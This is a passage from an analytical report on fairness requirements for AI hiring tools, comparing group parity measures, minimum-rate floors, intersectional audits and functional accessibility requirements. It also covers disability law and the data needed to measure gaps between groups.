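Contracts seldom require exact equality, and the four-fifths rule doesn't either. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that allowing some difference between groups makes it easier to meet several parity requirements at once. They counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that are arithmetically possible for two groups. If each rate may differ by up to five percentage points, many combinations are possible as long as the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

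The interview tool, with its 25-point gap, can also just keep all three measures within five points if it becomes more accurate. Suppose 90% of the applicants it passes from group A and 85% of those from group B are suitable, and it finds 75% of the suitable applicants in group A and 80% in group B. The false-positive rates are then 8.3% and 4.7%. That gap is only 3.6 points, but unsuitable applicants from group A still pass 1.8 times as often as those from group B. The impact ratio is about 0.56, because the tolerance doesn't limit the difference in pass rates.

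Bell and colleagues also searched real data from five sources for sets of people that a tool could select while keeping the three rates close. In data on employment in New York, where base rates by race ranged from about 42% to 50%, they found such sets for any number of places. In data on diabetes risk from a Bangladeshi hospital, where the base rate was 90% for women and 45% for men, they found them only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients. In data on a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rate was 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, they found none.

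The search used the true outcomes, which employers don't have when they interview applicants. It shows that fair selections often exist, but it is weaker evidence that a model could find them from what applicants say. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites another study, of 18 real datasets, to support the view that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The disagreement is over how near is near enough, and Smola and Smola put a price on it. For a pass-or-fail tool, add the gap in pass rates to the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The sum must be at least:

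|*p*_A − *p*_B| × |TPR − FPR|.

If the share of suitable applicants differs by 25 points between two groups, a tool that passes 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones must leave gaps between the groups that add up to 15 points. A more accurate tool must leave larger gaps.

Base rates may also change in response to the tool. If applicants prepare harder when passing is worth more to them, the employer can influence how many are suitable. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can then sometimes both hold. But if the standard is consistently harder for one group to meet, the stakes must also differ between groups, which would be hard to defend in a hiring process.

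### Choosing the measure by the harm

If no tool can meet every measure, whoever writes a requirement has to decide which inequality does the most harm. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) choose measures according to the harm at stake. In cancer screening, the serious error is a missed case, so equal opportunity is the appropriate measure. When police match faces against a list of wanted people, a false match is the serious error, so false-positive rates or predictive parity matter more.

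The false-positive rate and predictive parity are easy to confuse. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the first to the proportion of innocent people who are in jail, and the second to the proportion of people in jail who are innocent.

They suggest demographic parity for hiring, arguing that past decisions are probably prejudiced and that nobody agrees on who was truly suitable. Smola and Smola also name equal selection rates as a likely priority in hiring. Equal opportunity seems a more natural fit for the interview tool, because suitable applicants who fail have the most to complain about. But it requires knowing who is suitable, and employers lack that information. Pass rates are a second-best measure, but employers can count them.

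The requirement of equal false-positive rates has attracted the strongest criticism. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that people mistake a high rate for evidence that each member of the group faced a greater risk of error, when unequal base rates alone can make one group's rate higher. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate can fall while the number of wrong decisions stays the same. If 100 clearly unqualified people from group A apply for the job and the tool rejects them all, group A's false-positive rate drops from 20% to 13.3%, yet the tool treats every earlier applicant as it did before. A recruiter could therefore lower a group's rate by advertising in ways that attract more unqualified applicants from that group.

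This criticism is persuasive for a calibrated score, but less so when the outcome data are biased, because calibration then shows only that the score reproduces the bias evenly.

### Parity by making someone worse off

Every measure so far compares groups with each other, so a supplier can close a gap by raising one group's figure or lowering the other's. To lift the interview tool's impact ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, the supplier can pass 60 more people from group B, which raises that group's pass rate to 40%, or fail 75 more people from group A, which lowers that group's pass rate to 31.25%. Either change meets the contract's 80% requirement, although the second helps nobody in group B.

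A speech recogniser could reach equal error rates across accents by mishearing the best-served speakers more often. Philosophers call this levelling down. Accuracy isn't rationed, so these losses help no one else, and Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses of that kind. They do not object to losses when an employer has only 20 interview places, because some people must then lose for others to gain.

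Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Developers first relabel some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains and further false alarms are unacceptable, they can close it by relabelling borderline white patients as low risk. This second step makes the rates of missed cancers equal, but it leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and no Black patient better off.

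Parity requirements tend to worsen the better-off group's results even when no one intends it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the parity measure, and the changes that reduce accuracy least are to the cases the model is least sure about in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples that come with two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the examples they report, the software reached parity partly by lowering the better-off group's results. They also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Developers commonly report only the gap between groups, so readers of the results would not notice these losses.

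In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled US government claims of discrimination in housing adverts. It agreed to bring the mix of sexes and races that see an advert closer to the mix among the users eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the resulting system by buying 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the system on for one advert in each pair and off for the other.

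The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the mismatch was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for a hair product advert, both groups saw less of it. Six comparisons with $20 adverts are weak evidence about who is worse off, but the drop in overall reach is based on all 36 pairs.

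The settlement also counts views instead of people. As Imana and colleagues note, showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. They tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. So the lost reach came from Meta's design, which the settlement allowed.

### Floors instead of gaps

The most direct remedy is to replace the comparison with a minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach a stated level. For the interview tool, this might mean that at least 80% of suitable applicants in every listed group pass, or that the speech recogniser gets at least 95% of words right for every group. Making results worse for the best-served group wouldn't help a supplier meet either requirement.

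One test of a minimum rate of positive decisions used a standard income dataset, on which an ordinary classifier gives women far fewer positive decisions than men. As the minimum increased, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, after which both rates rose together. Overall accuracy was typically lower than with ordinary parity at the same level of inequality, because the model had to change decisions it was more confident about.

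A floor also has weaknesses. Someone has to choose the number, and a tool that recognizes 99% of one group's words and 95% of another's would meet a 95% floor despite the gap. A tool could also easily meet a floor on pass rates by passing nearly everyone. Still, a floor is closer to a functional requirement than parity is, because it states what each group must get without comparing groups.

Several recent papers develop variants with guarantees. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two ways of giving fairness more weight in a decision rule. Giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) looks for the model that maximizes the smallest relative improvement any group gets over an existing model. If the existing model is among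 the candidates, no group can end up worse off.

A requirement for equal benefit can also include a floor for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal benefit only among options that leave no group worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement. This may require a larger budget. In an environmental application, *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) found that a policy designed to equalise benefits reduced what the low-poverty group received. The budget had to rise from 20% to at least 30% to equalise benefits without giving that group less than it got from the best unconstrained policy at 20%.

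### Groups within groups

A floor or a parity measure protects only the groups on the list. For example, the tool might assess 100 applicants from each combination of two sexes and two races, and pass 50 of the Black men, 50 of the white women, 10 of the Black women and 10 of the white men. The pass rate is then 30% for women, for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants. An audit that checks sex and race separately finds perfect parity, although a Black woman has one-fifth the chance of passing that a white woman has.

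Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). Trewin's screen-reader users, who can all fail while disabled applicants as a whole reach parity, are another instance. The remedy is to require parity over a large collection *C* of subgroups that combinations of characteristics define. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the condition for pass rates in this form:

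the largest value, over all subgroups *c* in *C*, of |P(pass | in *c*) − P(pass | not in *c*)| is at most *ε*.

Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 59,048 subgroups if each may be present, absent or ignored, so an auditor needs an algorithm that can search for the worst-treated subgroup without checking every one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard machine learning problem in which a program must find a rule that predicts at least slightly better than chance. No fast method is known for the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well enough.

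Their training method sets two programs against each other. One proposes a decision rule, the other finds the subgroup that the rule treats most unequally, and the two repeat this until the worst gap is small. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes their 2019 follow-up, in which they found that common fairness methods often met parity on single characteristics but left substantial gaps for combinations of them.

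Finer groups also worsen the conflict between measures. Bell and colleagues show that the largest base-rate gap among intersections of sex and race is at least as big as the gap by sex or race alone, and usually bigger. Chouldechova's identity implies that bigger base-rate gaps force bigger differences in error rates. A requirement that adds intersections may therefore need looser tolerances.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids part of this difficulty. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup of a large collection, including overlapping ones:

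P(suitable | score *s*, in *c*) ≈ *s* for every score *s* and every subgroup *c* in *C*.

Multicalibration requires that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 on the interview tool be suitable among women, among Black applicants and among Black women over 50. Ordinary calibration by sex and by race could let the tool underrate Black women as long as it overrated others enough to balance the totals. Multicalibration can also be met when base rates differ between groups, and correcting a score to meet it generally makes the score more accurate, so developers have less reason to resist it than to resist most parity measures.

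Multicalibration does not equalise pass rates or false-positive rates, and Chouldechova's identity still applies to any cut-off the employer sets. It also depends on the records, so if past managers marked down people with deaf accents, a multicalibrated score would predict those low marks. If the data contain nothing that distinguishes those applicants from others, the collection *C* cannot include them as a group, and neither a parity audit nor multicalibration would show how the tool treats them.

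## Whether an ability category is just another group

If an auditor could identify applicants with deaf accents, they would become one more subgroup on the list. That invites the objection that functional requirements are not a separate form at all:

1. "Users who cannot hear" is a class of people.
2. A requirement about a class of people is a group requirement.
3. Therefore a functional requirement is a group requirement, and the two forms do not differ.

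If the objection is right, an employer who already tracks pass rates by sex and race can cover deaf applicants by tracking their pass rate too. The objection has some support in General Comment No. 2 (2014) of the CRPD Committee, which monitors the UN convention on disability rights: "Accessibility is related to groups, whereas reasonable accommodation is related to individuals." Reasonable accommodation, or reasonable adjustment in British law, is a change for one disabled person, such as extra time in a test.

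### Rules about members and rules about rates

It is true that users who cannot hear form a class, but so do people who left their glasses at home. Any description that fits several people picks out a class. Some functional requirements don't even mention one. The hearing criterion in EN 301 549 is about modes of operation, and a tester can check it in an empty room. The employer's contract sentence does mention people:

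For every applicant *x*: if *x* cannot hear or speak, *x* can complete every step.

A requirement about a class can be a rule about each member or a rule about a rate, so the weak premise is that every such requirement is a group requirement. The sentence above is a rule about each member. One deaf applicant who gets stuck breaches it, however well other deaf applicants do, and an analyst can check it without knowing how hearing applicants fared. The 80% sentence is a rule about a pass rate, so one woman's failure does not breach it, and an analyst needs a second group to check it. A speed limit applies to the class of drivers, but it is a rule about each driver, and police enforce it without comparing drivers' average speed with that of cyclists.

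The difference shrinks once a requirement allows some failures. An employer might ask that 95% of applicants who cannot hear complete every step, since a few people will abandon any interview for unrelated reasons. This sets a rate for a class, much like the floors that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose for protected groups, though it still involves no comparison with a second group. If the employer asks for equal completion rates among deaf and hearing applicants, the objection succeeds, because that requirement is parity across ability categories.

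The CRPD Committee's sentence gives the objection less support than it seems to. The committee goes on to say that countries must provide accessibility "before receiving an individual request". A station, for example, needs its ramp before the first wheelchair user arrives. The committee is describing when the duty begins, not asking anyone to compare rates.

### Who belongs to the category

A second reply is that an ability category is a different kind of class from a protected group. Membership depends on the relation between a person and a task, people can enter the category for as little as an afternoon, and nobody has to declare an identity. Trewin also argues that fairness for disabled people differs from fairness by age, gender or race. Some of these points are stronger than others.

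The point about tasks is sound. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) define disability much as Trewin does, but also include limits caused by a situation rather than a health condition. An applicant interviewed in a noisy hostel cannot hear the question either, and captions would help that applicant too.

Temporary membership is a weaker point, because people also enter and leave protected groups. The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, pregnancy and religion, which can all change. For disability, an impairment normally counts only if it has lasted twelve months or is likely to, as Binns and Kirkham (2021) explain in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*. Someone who cannot type for six weeks because of a broken wrist may therefore belong to the ability category without ever being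 disabled in law.

The strongest reason to treat an ability category as different from a group is that nobody has to declare an identity. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) draws the same distinction in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination* section, which bars employers from asking applicants about disability but lets them ask whether applicants can do job-related tasks. Interview software can likewise let everyone choose between speaking and typing without collecting anyone's reason for choosing to type.

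### The social model and the WHO classification

This reply is based on the social model of disability, which the sociologist Michael Oliver set out in 1983 and which also guided the drafters of EN 301 549. Under the older medical model, disability is a problem in a person's body or mind and the remedy is treatment, whereas under the social model the remedy is often to change the person's surroundings.

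The choice of disability model affects what developers build. In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) imagine software that helps officials review claims for disability benefits. Under the medical model, it searches the evidence for impairments that meet the eligibility rules. Under the social model, it looks for what claimants cannot do and what support would enable them to do it. The medical version would probably miss a person with severe arthritis who struggles badly in a job that involves a lot of walking but has no diagnosis that fits the official definition.

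The World Health Organization has tried to combine the two models in its *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (ICF, 2001). The ICF offers up to 1,424 codes for describing one person's situation, and a scale from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). It separates capacity, what a person can do in a standard setting, from performance, what the person does in everyday surroundings.

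One of its examples is a person without vocal cords who speaks with a device. In a standard setting, speaking is severely difficult without the device (3) and mildly difficult with it (1). In daily life it is moderately difficult (2), perhaps because of stress or other people's attitudes. The person speaks less well in daily life than the device allows, so something other than the missing vocal cords is also limiting their speech. A speech recogniser could add to the problem, since Guo and colleagues warn that recognisers may work poorly with the voices of speech-generating devices.

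The classification supports the reply in one important respect, because it sorts situations instead of people. WHO's *The ICF* (2024), a short overview, warns against using the classification to label disabled people as a separate social group. It produces a profile of each person, and where to draw the line between disability and no disability depends on the purpose. Writing "cannot hear" into a contract therefore divides a scale into two categories. Someone who can follow one speaker in a quiet room but loses track of a group discussion could fall on either side.

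The ICF still involves comparison. WHO measures a person's limits against a population norm, meaning what people without that health condition would be expected to do. Comparing one person with a norm differs from comparing the pass rates of two groups, but the objector can fairly point out that "cannot" relies on an idea of what most people can do.

### Power and identity

Some disability scholars think this neutral vocabulary leaves out what matters most. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe a third model, the relational one, which treats disability as a political identity that people share and organise around. Ability categories omit this identity. "Users who cannot look at a screen" includes both a blind campaigner and a driver watching the road, but only the campaigner belongs to a group that employers have turned away for decades.

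The same paper criticises gloves that turn sign language into speech or text. Such a glove lets a signer operate a voice system, so it might well satisfy a functional requirement. But Deaf people have to wear the equipment and adapt to hearing people, who don't have to change anything.

*What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) makes a related case against fairness measures. One of its examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and behaviour. Even if the software were equally accurate for every gender and race, it would still strengthen psychiatrists' control over who counts as autistic. Another example is computer vision for blind people, which moves judgement from the user to a company's software and can make surveillance technology look benign.

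Bennett and Keyes criticize fairness measures, but their criticism applies equally to functional requirements. An app that describes a street aloud meets a requirement to work without vision but resolves none of their complaints. They argue their case without measuring harm, and they offer buyers no alternative clause. Even so, they identify a real drawback of not asking who people are. An employer who never records disability can't notice a pattern of rejecting disabled people. WHO acknowledges a similar problem with its own wording, a danger of "sanitation of terms", because other people's reactions to a condition do not depend on what it is called.

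### Translating between the forms

If the two forms were really the same, it should be possible to rewrite any requirement from one into the other without loss. Start with the criterion "without vision". As a parity requirement it becomes:

P(completes the interview | without vision) = P(completes the interview | with vision).

The parity version accounts for how well the non-visual mode works, which the criterion leaves out. If that mode is so slow that half the blind applicants give up while nearly all the sighted ones finish, the product meets the criterion but fails parity. However, the parity version no longer guarantees that blind applicants can complete the interview. If the software crashes so often that only 60% of each group finish, parity holds exactly, even though 40% of blind applicants cannot complete the interview.

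Suppose a camera that checks applicants' identity fails to detect the faces of many people with dark skin. A parity requirement would require equal detection rates across races. Under a functional requirement, the camera would have to detect any face whose skin reflects between a stated minimum and maximum share of light, in stated lighting. A tester would need a light meter but no racial labels, and the requirement would protect dark-skinned people of any race. However, it works only if reflectance is the cause of the failures. If the developers trained the camera on too few Black faces, it might also handle some facial features or hairstyles badly, so it could pass the reflectance test and still miss the faces of many Black applicants.

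Binns and Kirkham describe a lending example that is easier to turn into a functional requirement. Some lenders report using models that treat correct capital letters in a loan application as a sign of creditworthiness, which could penalise dyslexic applicants who are able to repay. A functional requirement could say that correcting the capitals in an application must not change its score. The lender can test this by submitting each application twice, with and without the corrections. The rule would also help people who learned English late or who typed on a phone, without identifying any of them.

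Both of these translations depend on knowing which feature of a person the system mishandles, and often nobody knows. The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that people who claim indirect discrimination need not explain why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage, as long as it does. A group's worse results can therefore support a complaint before anyone has found the cause, whereas someone writing a functional requirement has to name the missing ability or input.

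A rule against a recruiter's prejudice cannot be written in functional terms. Suppose a recruiter watches the recorded answers and marks Black applicants down. The applicants can hear, see and speak, and the software has accepted everything they supplied, so there is no missing ability to work around and no mode to add. The employer could sensibly require the mark to stay the same if the applicant's race were different, but that rule names a protected characteristic, so it is a ban on direct discrimination and not a functional requirement.

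Requirements can't be divided simply into functional ones for disability and parity for race. The ICF excludes restrictions that come from race, gender or religion, but it covers prejudice about health. One of WHO's cases is a person with vitiligo, a skin condition, whose neighbours mistake it for leprosy. Another is a person who has recovered from a psychotic episode but still carries the stigma of having been a "mental patient". Neither has any loss of capacity, so captions, keyboards and other ways of operating a product would not help them.

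WHO also describes four people with severe mobility impairments who have trouble at work:

- An employer rejects one because the workplace has no speech-recognition software to replace the keyboard.
- One can do the job but finds that the employer has already filled its quota of disabled workers.
- One uses a wheelchair and cannot get into the building.
- One gets the job but cannot reach the rest areas where colleagues talk, and may miss promotion as a result.

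Functional requirements on the software, the entrance and the rest areas would remove most of these barriers, but they would not help the person whom the quota excludes. In that case, the employer has treated a target for a group as a limit and used it to turn away someone who could do the work.

### Dialects, slurred speech and sign language

The objection is hardest to answer for speech recognition. Guo and colleagues say that recognisers handle accents badly, including deaf accents, as well as dysarthria, a condition that slurs speech. In the interview, a dialect speaker and a person with dysarthria belong to the same ability category of people whose speech this recogniser cannot transcribe.

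The category of people a speech recogniser fails to understand is no use in a contract, because who belongs to it depends on the product, and a better recogniser would leave no one in it. The employer could instead list the kinds of speech the recogniser must handle and set a maximum error rate for each. But a list of dialects soon starts to resemble a list of ethnic groups, which makes the functional requirement hard to distinguish from a minimum standard for protected groups.

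The employer could also leave the recogniser unchanged and require a way to type. Both applicants could then finish, but the dialect speaker may reasonably object that there is nothing wrong with the way they talk and that they have to work around a fault in the software. The person with dysarthria might make the same objection. Equal error rates across kinds of speech would address this complaint better than a keyboard does, provided the supplier achieves them by improving the worst results.

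The law treats these two applicants differently even though the software fails them in the same way. Dysarthria can count as a disability, so the person who has it can ask for an accommodation. A dialect is not an impairment, so its speaker would usually have to argue discrimination by race or national origin. The ICF would separate them too, since a dialect is not a health condition. The voice criteria in the accessibility standards cover both applicants because they require only that the product work without the user's voice. Here a functional requirement covers more people than the theory and the disability law behind it.

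English captions meet the hearing criterion because they do not require hearing, but they may be in a second language for a deaf person whose first language is American Sign Language. Guo and colleagues class American Sign Language as a minority language and suggest that conversational AI may need to support signing. The CRPD Committee recognises the general problem, giving the example of a blind person who does not read Braille and may be unable to use even a product that follows the accessibility standard.

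Many signers regard themselves as members of a language community rather than as people with hearing loss. Binns and Kirkham note that British law nevertheless protects culturally Deaf people through their impairment, which can entitle them to an interpreter. A contract can avoid deciding whether signers are disabled people, a linguistic minority or both. It can require that an applicant who communicates only in American Sign Language be able to understand and answer every interview question. This is a functional requirement, and the same wording would work for Spanish.

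### Screening out a group and screening out a person

US law has two nearly identical tests for employment criteria that apply to everyone but exclude some people. Under both, the employer has to justify the criterion as related to the job. Claims of disparate impact, the doctrine now in dispute between the Justice Department and its critics, usually rely on group statistics to show this exclusion. The ADA covers criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities", so excluding a single person is enough.

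The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), which was non-binding guidance, explains why the difference matters for AI. Vendors who call a tool "bias-free" have typically compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool to narrow the gaps. Doing the same for disability would not stop the tool from screening out a particular disabled person, because "[e]ach disability is unique". In its example, an employer requires a score of 90% on a video game that tests memory, and a blind applicant with an excellent memory fails because they cannot play it. The game may still be a valid test of memory for most people, and other disabled applicants may do well on it, but neither fact justifies rejecting the blind applicant if they could do the job.

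The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* notes that a transport agency whose hiring software works for blind applicants may still break the law if the software discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

Another ADA provision comes close to being a functional requirement. When an applicant's disability impairs "sensory, manual, or speaking skills", the employer must choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. An employer interviewing accountants may not treat slurred speech as a sign of poor reasoning, though one auditioning newsreaders can probably take speech into account.

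D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue involves both kinds of test. Her claim about the missing captions requires no figures about other deaf applicants, but her claim about speech recognition and race concerns a pattern, which one interview cannot establish.

The UK's Equality Act has a similar pair of rules. Indirect discrimination covers a practice that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Binns and Kirkham point out that claimants can use statistics to show this disadvantage but do not have to, so even the group test does not always require comparing rates. The duty to make reasonable adjustments also involves a comparison, but between one disabled person and people who are not disabled. It protects that person when a practice puts them at a substantial disadvantage.

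A third British rule is the clearest legal example of a disability rule that is not a group requirement, because it requires no comparison with other people. An employer may not treat someone unfavourably because of something that arises from their disability, unless the employer can justify doing so. If interview software gives an applicant a low score because of slurred speech caused by a disability, the applicant does not have to show how anyone else scored.

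Disability law also differs from parity in being asymmetric. British employers may treat disabled people more favourably than others, and the duty to make reasonable adjustments often requires them to. Binns and Kirkham suggest that an employer might reweight or discount the software's score for an applicant with a speech impairment, although data protection law restricts this when the decision is fully automated. Adjusting scores by sex or race would normally be direct discrimination.

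A weakness of individual duties is that they often begin late. A British employer has to make adjustments only for a disability it knows or ought to know about, while a business that serves the public has to prepare for disabled customers it has not met. A job applicant may therefore have to raise the problem, and perhaps sue, before an employer changes anything. By contrast, the sentence in the employer's contract about applicants who cannot hear or speak would require the supplier to add captions and typed answers before the first interview.

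## How much data and disclosure each form needs

To compare the pass rates of deaf and hearing applicants, an employer has to know who is deaf. Usually only the applicants can supply that information, and they have good reason not to share it. Trewin cites a field experiment in which some job applicants' cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome. Those letters received 26% fewer positive responses, although the disability was unlikely to affect productivity in the job. Applicants also can't control who receives the information after they disclose it. According to Trewin, ACT, which runs a US college admissions test, passed students' disability details to colleges and sold them to third parties.

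### How many people disclose

Employers' own records show few disabled staff. In Disability:IN's *2025 Disability Index* (2025), 92% of the large companies surveyed encouraged employees to identify themselves as disabled, but the median international self-identification rate was 3.5%. When the consulting firm BCG asked nearly 28,000 employees in 16 countries, about 25% reported a disability or a health condition that limits a major life activity. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since someone with a bad back may report a limiting condition without thinking of themselves as disabled.

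Other surveys find higher rates of disclosure. In a Deloitte survey of 10,000 people with disabilities, chronic health conditions or neurodivergence, 88% had told at least one person at work and 78% had told the personnel department (Fortune, 2024). But people who will discuss a disability with a pollster are probably more open than average, and telling the personnel department about a disability to get a better chair is different from disclosing it on a job application. In Signal49's Canadian report *Supporting Employees with Disabilities*, 70.7% of respondents had disclosed to their employer but only 57.0% had done so while applying for jobs, and 69.2% worried that disclosure could hurt their chances of being hired.

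A disclosure rate of 57% would be tolerable if the people who disclosed were typical. Suppose 100 deaf applicants take the interview and 50 pass, the same rate as hearing applicants. The 57 who disclose include most of those who struggled and asked for help. Only 20 of the 57 pass, compared with 30 of the 43 who do not disclose. The employer's records then show a pass rate of 35% for deaf applicants, which suggests discrimination even though the actual rates are equal. If instead the people who expect to do well are the ones who disclose, the records can hide a real gap.

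### What employers may ask

US law has recently made the labels harder to collect. From 2013, many federal contractors had to invite every applicant to say whether they had a disability, and compare their workforce with a goal of 7% disabled employees. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) ended both requirements in August 2026. The department reasoned that the ADA bars employers from asking applicants about disability, and that inviting an answer counts as asking, even if applicants may decline. This departs from the EEOC's long-standing guidance, which allowed such invitations for affirmative action.

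Sources disagree on how far the change goes. The department states that it no longer requires contractors to ask about disability, but does not forbid those who believe they have a lawful basis from asking. In *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, Goldstein (2026) advises employers that they may no longer invite applicants to identify themselves as disabled after the rule takes effect on 21 September. Goldstein also warns that contractors whose state or city requires disability data risk breaching one law by asking and another by not asking.

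The department suggested several things contractors could do instead. One, a functional requirement in this report's terms, was to make online applications and assessments work with screen readers, voice-to-text software and other assistive technology, which would remove barriers "without requiring data collection".

British law is less restrictive, though it treats disability as "special category" data, so an employer needs both an ordinary legal basis for using the information and one of ten further conditions. Consent will rarely suffice, because few applicants feel free to refuse a prospective employer. But Binns and Kirkham (2021) concluded that other conditions let a supplier record disability to compare a video tool's performance for people with and without speech impairments. Non-disclosure is therefore a bigger obstacle than data protection law for an employer in Britain who only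 wants to test for parity.

### Substitutes for complete records

A voluntary survey is the simplest substitute. LinkedIn asks its US members about their race, and about 6% have answered. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that the company did not rely on those answers alone because the sample was too sparse and its members had selected themselves. Statistical corrections for the self-selection correctly identified the direction of a bias but did not reliably estimate its size.

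Making the survey anonymous might encourage more people to answer, but the U.S. Department of Labor rejected that proposal too. It objected that an anonymous question still counts as an inquiry under the ADA, and that anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small pool. For example, if an employer interviews twelve people and reports that its one blind applicant failed, everyone involved can identify that applicant.

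Alternatively, a trusted third party can hold the labels and give the employer only group averages. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, a 2026 paper on insurance, recommends this as often more reliable than guessing people's race. Airbnb and Meta both use outside organisations in their fairness measurements, according to Osoba and colleagues. LinkedIn does the work in-house, with one team holding the data on race and another holding the scores. Encryption lets the teams calculate averages without seeing each other's records. These arrangements protect labels well once they have been collected, but they do little for an applicant who won't tell anyone, which is the main difficulty with disability.

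LinkedIn fills the gap for race by using census tables to estimate, from a member's surname and location, the probability that the member belongs to each of six racial categories. Surnames and neighbourhoods reveal almost nothing about deafness, but behaviour may reveal more. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that disability is increasingly easy to detect from data such as mouse movements, and treats this as a danger to privacy. An employer who infers Parkinson's disease from a shaky cursor may learn something the applicant has chosen not to disclose or does not know. Binns and Kirkham point out that in British law, data that reveal a disability count as special category data even if nobody has explicitly recorded the disability.

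Inference also works poorly for rare conditions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants have a certain disability, and a program correctly classifies 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who don't. It flags 95 applicants with the disability and 495 without it, so 84% of the flagged group was flagged by mistake. If 40% of applicants with the disability pass and 50% of the rest do, about 48% of the flagged group passes, and a ten-point gap appears to be less than two points. LinkedIn's privacy technique for survey answers, which randomly changes some of them so that nobody can be sure what a given member replied, has the same problem. Flipping 5% of yes-or-no answers about this disability would put the same proportion of people in the "yes" group by mistake.

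An analyst can correct for known error rates in guessed labels, but the correction magnifies the noise, and the rates are seldom known. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows with counterexamples that a model can satisfy demographic parity on the guessed labels but violate it on the true ones. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, still describes guessed labels as valuable when nothing better is available. That seems reasonable for large groups whose membership is easy to guess, but few disability groups are both large and easy to guess.

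Partial labels look more promising in Tomar (2025), *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* Tomar used US census survey data to run audits that recommend one of several methods for making a model fairer, and hid some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with every label and a new random seed, which changed it in 53.8%. With no labels at all, the methods all produced the same ordinary model, so there was nothing to choose between. The experiment suggests that developers can choose a remedy with incomplete labels, but Tomar measured the results using the full labels, so it doesn't show that auditors can measure a gap between groups without full labels.

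Another approach, individual fairness, drops groups and requires that similar applicants get similar results. Trewin points out that a tester can check this without knowing who is disabled. But someone has to define "similar", and the definition can reintroduce unfairness. If it includes the time taken on an online test, a screen-reader user and a sighted applicant with the same knowledge don't count as similar.

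### How many applicants a comparison takes

Suppose these problems disappeared and every applicant disclosed everything. The employer would still need enough people in each group to tell a real gap from luck. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a gap where none exists (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist (the power). For two equal groups with true pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

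*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For pass rates of 40% and 50%, which give an impact ratio of 0.8, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more careful version gives about 390.

If the comparison group is very large, chance hardly affects its pass rate, and its term in the formula is close to zero. The small group then needs 7.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01, or about 190 people. If that group makes up 1% of applicants, the employer needs about 19,000 applicants. Few vacancies attract that many, and an employer who pools several years of hiring will probably mix results from different versions of the software.

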